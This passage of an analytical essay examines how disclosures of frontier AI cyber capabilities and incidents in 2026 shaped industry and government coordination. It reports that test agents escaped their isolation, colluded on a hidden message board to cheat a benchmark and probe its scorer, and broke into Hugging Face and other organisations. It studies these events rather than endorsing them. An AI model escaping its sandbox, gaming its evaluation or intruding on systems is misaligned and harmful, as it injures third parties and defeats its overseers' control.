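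These tests supported the claim that the model was unusually good at cyberattacks. But they used targets that AISI had set up for testing, so they could not confirm that Anthropic had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compiled the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. According to Epoch AI, people who had called the two models equal had often used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

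The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the software flaws Anthropic had announced. But AISLE knew which flaws it was looking for, while Mythos Preview had to search for them, so AISLE's result does not reproduce Anthropic's. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it worked better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

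If older models can find many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, defenders without access to it could start looking for them at once. Attackers could too, so keeping Mythos Preview off the market would give less protection than the announcement suggests.

### The meeting at the Treasury

On the day of publication, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

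By meeting in one room, the bank chiefs also learned that their competitors had heard the warning and that both officials took it seriously. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence was informative. The Trump administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk, and Powell's involvement suggested that the meeting was about the financial system rather than the dispute.

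The private meeting stayed secret for two days, until Bloomberg reported it on the Thursday. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed it on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). On the Friday the Bank of Canada met the country's major banks to discuss Mythos, and the Bank of England was reportedly planning a similar meeting with banks and insurers. The following week the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told its readers in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) that the model posed risks for all companies. The firm led with the officials' warning rather than Anthropic's announcement. Readers who distrusted a company's description of its own product may have been more convinced by two senior officials making time for a meeting about it.

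The authorities themselves had trouble getting access to the model. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* reported that the Treasury was still trying to obtain it a week after the meeting, to look for vulnerabilities. In July, CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve had lacked access for at least three months after it warned the banks. Other institutions had used that time to begin fixing their systems. The Fed declined to comment, and CNBC could not determine whether the Fed had gained access since.

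For months the Fed warned others about a model that it could not try out on its own systems. It had learned about the danger from the published results, but Anthropic still decided who could use the model. On 1 May Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that its supervisors would keep considering how to oversee banks as they learned more about Mythos and the models that would follow, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

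### How many flaws did defenders find and fix?

At the launch, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic checks each report before sending it, partly to avoid flooding the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. The maintainers then have to write a fix. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws the project had fixed.

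Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations publicly recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expects these totals to rise, because organisations often record flaws some time after finding them.

Companies with access to the model also reported good results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, likened it to elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, which had also used OpenAI's models, claimed to have done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

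These numbers count recorded flaws, whether or not they have been repaired, and even a repaired flaw remains exploitable on any machine whose owner has not installed the update. Increased spending may also explain more of the rise than the new model does. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, OpenAI was paying for defensive work through its own programme, Daybreak, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. Comparing these results with those of similar organisations that had the same budget but only older models would help separate the two effects.

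### What did publication add to the private briefings?

Defenders clearly did prepare together in the spring of 2026. That does not show that they needed a public announcement to do it.

Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials before 7 April. The bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting, and CNBC reported, according to OODA Loop, that they received the invitation to the Treasury around the time of a dinner early that week. The Treasury meeting was on Tuesday, so the dinner was probably on Monday, before Anthropic published anything. Vice President Vance and Bessent had also questioned technology companies about AI security before the release, according to torre.news' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s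 AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces part of Bessent's concern to warnings about the systems that banks use to send each other money. After the meeting, a Treasury spokesman told CBS News that a White House taskforce was already carrying out the first phases of a plan (*Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*).

This makes it likely that officials would have warned the largest banks even if Anthropic had kept quiet. But publication may have affected the timing. If the officials knew when the announcement was coming, they had a reason to speak to the banks before journalists and worried customers did. Fortune's story had also been public for twelve days, so the leak may have influenced the meeting even if the announcement did not.

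There is even less reason to credit publication for the Glasswing partners' work, because many of them had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. They needed access to the model, which Anthropic could have given them under a confidentiality agreement. The rise in recorded flaws is therefore evidence for sharing a model with defenders, but it is little evidence for or against disclosing its capabilities to the public.

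Publication reached people nobody had chosen to inform. AISLE could test other models on Anthropic's examples because Anthropic had published descriptions of them. In a 3 June letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, the signatories relied on published reports about Mythos when they accused Bessent of weakening bank supervision as the threat from AI grew. At a House hearing, Bill Foster asked the bank regulators which banks, or how many, had access to the model. They declined to share details, according to Punchbowl News' *Regulators dodge Qs on megabanks, Mythos*.

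It is less clear that anyone needed common knowledge. A bank that installs a security update is safer whatever other banks do, so it has reason to act as soon as it believes the warning. The payment system is a partial exception. Each bank's precautions are worth more there if the others take them too, because even a well-protected bank cannot send money if the network is down or the receiving bank is offline. But a few large banks and their regulators can deal with much of that problem in a closed meeting, as they did on 7 April.

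Wide awareness of the danger also didn't make the US government act quickly. By late May, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) was reporting a turf clash in which Bessent thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly, and the White House had just delayed an executive order on AI again. The officials involved all knew about Mythos and knew that their colleagues did, but they still had to settle who was in charge and how fast to move.

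### Did developers agree to hold back?

Defending software together is different from agreeing not to build or release models that can attack it. Evidence of such an agreement would be a developer delaying or restricting a model on condition that its rivals did the same, or several developers following a shared rule even though it put them at some disadvantage.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic invited other AI companies to help set standards for the industry, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. It did not ask them to agree to stop developing cyber capabilities like Mythos Preview's. In the same announcement, it argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, which is a reason to continue building more capable models.

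Google's participation shows that a competitor will cooperate on defence, but Google got help securing its own software and gave up nothing in the race to build better models. Joining Glasswing is therefore a good choice for a company even if it would gain by continuing development while its rivals paused.

Anthropic gave up potential sales by not offering Mythos Preview to everyone. It said it needed better safeguards against misuse before it could release such models widely. Hassett said instead that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". In both accounts, the decision did not depend on what OpenAI or Google did.

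Anthropic restricted who could use the model but kept improving what its models could do. Nine weeks after the announcement it released Mythos 5, which scored modestly higher on cyber benchmarks. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 by then. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Both companies seem to have followed their own release plans, and to have been more cautious about who used their models than about how capable the models became. A developer might have quietly delayed a model because of what it read in April, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from an ordinary delay, including rivals that might have held back themselves if they had known.

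## What followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face?

OpenAI had much less choice about when to disclose than Anthropic had with its results on Claude Mythos Preview. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. By mid-September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each confirmed that their models had also broken into real organisations during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

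### What happened in July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it builds into its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. They got around both restrictions and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

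Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know which model the system used. It had already closed the flaws and called in the police, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face had used an open model on its own machines. It recommended that other defenders get such a model ready in advance. An organisation could follow this advice without knowing who the attacker was or what other organisations were doing.

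On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later a security alert inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they connected it to the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, while OpenAI emphasises its own alert. Both accounts could be true, since the alert showed OpenAI that its agents were misbehaving and Hugging Face's disclosure probably made it easier to recognise one of their targets.

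### What the August reports established

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

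The investigators also gave a different explanation of the attack from the one OpenAI published in July, which was that the models went to Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the test. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that the agents had found a general way to produce the answers within hours. The reason they most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually make the check they were trying to get past. A developer who had read only the July announcement might have concluded that hiding the answers better would prevent a repeat.

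OpenAI blamed much of the incident on impossible tasks. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also admitted missing early warning signs. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

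The outside investigators could not confirm all of this. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned repairs, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, which is believable because it embarrasses the company. They also have to rely on OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, a claim that makes the company look better.

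Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the agents' instructions, which other developers could have used. When Anthropic examined its own incidents, it concluded that its model would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were out of bounds.

### Five disclosures in nine weeks

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents two days after OpenAI's announcement, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives as the reason for the search. The company searched 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. On 27 July it told the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its account. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed the break-ins.

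All three incidents happened in tests run with Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Meta's incident was similar. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported it, citing unnamed sources, and Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Meta then confirmed it. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's statement to Wednesday 5 August.

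Google's case took much longer to become public. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, again during Irregular's tests. Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, but Google disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google confirmed the story on 18 September.

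| Who disclosed | Date | When it happened | Delay | What prompted the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 July | 11–13 July | 3–5 days | It detected the attack |
| OpenAI | 21 July | 11–13 July | 8–10 days | An internal alert, after Hugging Face's announcement |
| Anthropic | 30 July | From April | 3–4 months for the earliest | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | 5 August | Unclear | Unclear | A press report |
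| Google | 18 September | May | About 4 months | Questions from a newspaper |

The delays in the table include time before a company knew about its incidents as well as time after. Anthropic took months to notice its incidents, then published within a week. Google took about seven weeks to confirm its incidents after Irregular told it about them.

(Some reports also link OpenAI's incidents to Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) is one of them. But OpenAI's account places the Hugging Face attack in tests on its own research systems, so these reports may refer to something else.)

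OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to work with Irregular to search Anthropic's records. Irregular then told the other developers about their own incidents. Without the announcement, some of these break-ins might have gone unnoticed for much longer, since at least two of the victims did not know about them. OpenAI could have prompted Anthropic's review with a private message, but it would have had to think of sending one and be willing to tell a rival about its failure.

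Victims need to know about a break-in whether or not the public does, but companies can also be slow to tell them. OpenAI learned in August of a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and nearly six weeks later. Anthropic, by contrast, began telling its victims three days after it had found all three incidents. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

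### Does silence give a company away?

A well-known argument in economics would explain why one disclosure leads to others. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can either prove it or keep quiet. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be.

If every seller keeps quiet, buyers expect a product worth 50, so every seller whose product is worth more does better by proving it. Buyers then expect only 25 from the sellers who are still quiet, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call the process unravelling, because buyers end up learning as much from silence as they would from an admission.

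By this argument, AI developers with clean records would announce them first. Customers and regulators would then suspect the companies that stayed silent, and a company with a minor incident would disclose it so that nobody assumed something worse.

Anthropic's announcement has some of this character. To show that its news was milder than OpenAI's, Anthropic stressed that its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. It also stressed that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

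The rest of the table doesn't fit the unravelling theory well. OpenAI had the most serious incident and was the first developer to disclose, though only after its victim had gone public. Google's news was comparatively good by its own account, since it said the model had caused no damage and had stopped each time it realised where it was. Unravelling predicts that a company in this position would disclose early, but Google decided that the incidents did not warrant disclosure. Google and Meta, two of the four developers, confirmed their incidents only after journalists had the story.

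One explanation is that outsiders did not know whether Google had anything to disclose. Suppose that 40% of developers who search their old tests find a break-in, and that only those who find nothing report their results. If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a silent developer has searched, the chance that it is hiding a break-in is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If they are 95% sure that it has searched, the chance rises to 0.38/0.43, or about 88%. A company can therefore stay silent fairly safely as long as outsiders think it may not have searched.

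A developer that discloses can also expect bad headlines and perhaps a subpoena. Google may have preferred to face vague suspicion instead.

The earlier disclosures may still have helped bring Google's case to light by showing journalists where to look. Anthropic had named Irregular on 30 July, and by 7 August Semafor was reporting on how many leading developers relied on it. This could have made it easier for a reporter to find someone who knew about Google's case, even if Google's silence had not looked suspicious.

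### The pauses of August and September

On 7 August, OpenAI warned that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability. On 18 August, it announced that it was slowing down training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face incident and the separate evidence about Astra as reasons. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it also shifted resources towards safety. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

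Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of trouble. According to an AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic's incidents also led to a temporary halt in training. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work at around the same time, but each cited its own problems, and neither appears to have made its pause conditional on the other's.

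OpenAI would have had good reason to pause even if nobody outside had found out. Its agents had gained administrator control over part of its own research systems, and it needed to repair those systems before it could safely continue. The pause is therefore much better evidence of what a developer may do after discovering a danger than of what public disclosure adds.

Publication did, however, draw in customers and officials who could penalize carelessness. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust and that customers were giving more attention to security when they chose suppliers. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe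 into Hugging Face breach*.

The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The pause was a unilateral response to a new incident.

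OpenAI reported the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. Unless it learned of the restart some other way, a rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have spent those three weeks holding back alone.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for a slowdown across the industry. Its title resembles that of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

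It is harder to say how much the disclosures contributed to this. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* describes a worldwide debate set off by the break-ins and mentions Amodei's proposal as part of it. But the July statement shows that many people inside the companies already wanted a way to slow down, and it cites the automation of AI research as the reason.

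The endorsements were public, so each of the four companies could see that the others had made them. Players in the coordination game described earlier lacked this kind of information. A developer that wanted to pause but feared being the only one now had some evidence that its main rivals felt the same way. In their endorsements, the companies did not specify who would stop what, or when. Four days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

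Some important companies did not join in. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump were among those who opposed new regulation. They argued that companies could regulate themselves. If a slowdown needs every capable developer to take part, even four willing companies may hesitate when a fifth has not made the same promise.

Some cooperation had begun before the essay. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed this at a briefing in Washington. This was a joint response, but it had started privately, and collaborating on safety does not require anyone to train models more slowly.

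### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic had also publicly pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, and Altman responded directly by promising that OpenAI would do the same. His response is one of the clearest examples of publicity affecting another developer. The pledge was also fairly easy to match, because a company that lets evaluators in when its rivals do not takes on some extra work and risks an embarrassing report, but can keep building models.

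Evaluators used the opportunity to act together. On 18 September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which welcomed the companies' statements and set conditions, such as full editorial control for evaluators and no payment that depends on what they find. An evaluator negotiating alone might have given way on such points for fear that the company would choose a competitor. A public list of conditions makes it harder for the company to switch to a less demanding evaluator, provided enough good evaluators stick to the list.

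Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September. This was a joint response because the companies all accepted the same commitments, which were voluntary and included working with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since carried out their promises to different degrees. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and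 did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord, a later and weaker commitment, let OpenAI retreat from that pledge.

Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set deadlines, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They are also to announce by the end of the year how they will ensure that their models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This last requirement closely matches what had gone wrong in the summer and is the part of the accord's implementation most obviously connected to the disclosures.

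### Did developers agree to slow down?

The table below classifies the main responses as joint (developers acted under shared terms), parallel (several developers took similar steps separately), or unilateral (one developer acted alone).

| Response | Kind | Stated reason or immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic searches its old tests, July | Unilateral | OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work, July and August | Parallel | Their own incidents and, for OpenAI, Astra's capabilities |
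| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic work together on safety, by September | Joint | Growing concern about AI |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for evaluators, 12 September | Parallel | For OpenAI, Anthropic's promise |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Unilateral | A new escape |
| Six companies sign the White House accord, 29 September | Joint | A government initiative on AI safety |

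Anthropic is the only developer that explicitly attributed one of these responses, its search, to another developer's disclosure of an incident. The joint responses concern safety work and auditing, while the actual pauses were individual companies' decisions about their own models.

The companies' leaders were still asking for binding limits at the end of November. On the 30th, Amodei published a second part of his essay, suggesting that Congress consider making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, and wrote that only law could ensure everyone complied. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each further step. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a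 repost of an Axios article, there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to impose rules that only large companies could afford.

By then the leading developers knew about the dangers, had heard each other call for a slower pace, and could point to several incidents known across the industry. If they had all preferred a joint pause and trusted each other to keep to it, they might have arranged one without Congress, although competition law could have complicated the talks. Amodei's insistence on a legal mandate suggests that he expected some companies to carry on if they were free to. Anthropic had meanwhile pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. There is no sign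 that it had asked its rivals to do the same.

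## Do disclosures change what people believe others believe?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others don't. According to doc.surf's *pluralistic ignorance*, Floyd Allport argued in 1924 that people often don't act on a conviction unless they believe those around them share it, and he and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term in 1931. Pluralistic ignorance could help explain why widespread worry about AI produces little joint action. If so, making people's views public might help even if nobody changed their own view.

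### A majority that thinks it is a minority

*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* surveyed a representative sample of 6,119 Americans about their own views on climate change and their guesses about other Americans' views. Between 66% and 80% supported the major policies in the survey, but respondents guessed, on average, that only 37% to 43% did. Between 80% and 90% of Americans underestimated how common these views were. In Scientific American's *Climate Change Actions Are Far More Popular Than People in U.S. Realize*, one of the researchers said the team had expected a fairly large error, but not one that made a majority view look like a minority one.

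Such a mistake can sustain itself, because supporters who think they are outnumbered don't raise the subject, and other supporters take their silence for disagreement. A legislator who makes the same mistake will expect to lose votes for backing a policy that most voters want.

People also tend to assume that others resemble them, so supporters may give higher estimates of public support than opponents do, even when both groups underestimate it. Researchers therefore have to compare people's estimates with the actual level of support to detect pluralistic ignorance.

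Correcting a mistaken belief in public is easy, at least in a small room. The Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* describes a conference speaker who asked the audience what percentage of people were sceptical of climate change. Some said 30% and others 50%, and the speaker then revealed that it was around 5%. Everyone learned the figure together, after hearing others guess far too high.

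To learn how many others are alarmed by a dangerous-capability finding, people have to look beyond the finding itself, to how others react, what they sign and what they tell pollsters.

### What do people think others believe about AI?

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure what people think others believe about AI risk or regulation. Researchers know how to run one, since data on perceived public support for climate action already cover 125 countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) used those data to test whether AI models can predict perceived support.

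The closest study about AI measured the beliefs of AI agents, not people. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), language-model agents discussed a policy that 80% of them privately opposed. The researchers then asked the dissenting agents to estimate what share privately opposed it. The average estimate was 66% for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. Agents built on Kimi conformed more in discussion than those built on GPT-4o-mini and underestimated the opposition by more. This shows how outward agreement can mislead an observer, but it is not evidence about what voters or AI developers believe.

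Without a survey, it is hard to know whether people overestimate or underestimate others' concern about AI, if they misjudge it at all. A Republican legislator who listens to President Trump's objections to regulation might underestimate how many Republican voters are worried, while someone who reads about AI every day might overestimate how much the rest of the country cares.

### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

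An open letter can show people directly what others think. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* calls in a single sentence for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Its introduction says that voicing such concerns can be difficult and that the statement is "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share them.

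The signatories of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three rival developers, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. After that, none of the three could reasonably think he was the only one willing to describe the danger in the statement's terms. But the statement was only one sentence long and left open what anyone should do. A short text makes it easier to collect signatures from people who otherwise disagree, but it reveals less about how they will act.

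*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings of this kind increased public interest in AI regulation, and argues that people react badly to being told about existential risk. This gives reason to doubt that such statements mobilise the public. But the Center for AI Safety was also trying to show how many experts were concerned, and it could have done that without increasing interest in regulation.

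### "Pacing the Frontier"

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" worked at the AI companies. The letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That day, SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 names, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines, and MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) put the number above 1,200. By 2 August it was 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei and, according to Willison, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

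The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not call for an immediate pause, so someone who thought a pause in 2026 would be a mistake could sign.

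OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. It said it expected that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman had also become more open to the idea. After the break-in, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

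If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios says, knowing that their rivals' staff would like to slow down is not enough to make them slow down. In that case, it makes sense to ask governments for ways to check and enforce a slowdown.

The letter showed employees at each company that many people at rival companies shared their concern, but not what proportion of employees agreed. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or not heard about the letter in time. Support from executives also makes the signatures harder to interpret. An Anthropic employee took little risk by signing something the chief executive had signed, but may have signed partly to fit in.

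### Why an employee might wait for others

Dana, an engineer at the hypothetical company Birch, thinks the company should be more careful. She values staying silent at 0 and signing a letter that reaches 100 names at 1. She values signing a letter that falls short at −4, because her managers will notice the few people who signed. If the letter has probability q of reaching 100 names, signing is worth q − 4(1 − q), or 5q − 4, so she should sign only if q is at least 80%.

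Most of her colleagues may agree with her and be making the same calculation. If each thinks that few others are concerned, they will all estimate q at well below 80% and stay silent, and the letter will fail even though it had enough potential signatories.

A conditional pledge removes most of the risk. The organisers collect names in confidence and publish them only if at least 100 people sign. Otherwise the names stay confidential, and Dana is no worse off than if she had stayed silent. Signing is now worth q, so any chance of success makes it worthwhile. She can sign without knowing what her colleagues think, and she will learn their views if the letter succeeds.

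Dana does have to trust the organisers to keep a failed list private. If there is a 5% chance that it leaks, signing is worth q − 0.2(1 − q), so she needs q to be at least 17%, which is still far below 80%. The pledge also doesn't help with people who would be just as happy for the letter to succeed without their names on it.

"Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,100 names on its first day, so the organisers must have gathered many of them beforehand. This gave early signatories some of the same protection, because nobody had to be the first to appear in public. Five days later the total was only 190 above SiliconANGLE's launch-day count. That doesn't suggest that many people had been waiting to see others sign before adding their own names, though the organisers may already have reached most of those willing to sign.

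Employees had also seen a precedent in the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI had signed it, urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI.

Companies could use conditional pledges too. Birch and Cedar might each sign a promise to pause that takes effect only if both sign. In the coordination game described earlier, a company that signed alone would continue and get 2, instead of pausing and getting 0.

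The pledge helps even in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as somebody can enforce it. Cedar can't get the payoff of 5 by refusing to sign while Birch pauses, because its refusal cancels Birch's promise. If there are ten companies and nine signatures are enough, each company may hold out in the hope of being the one that doesn't have to pause.

### Did public opinion move?

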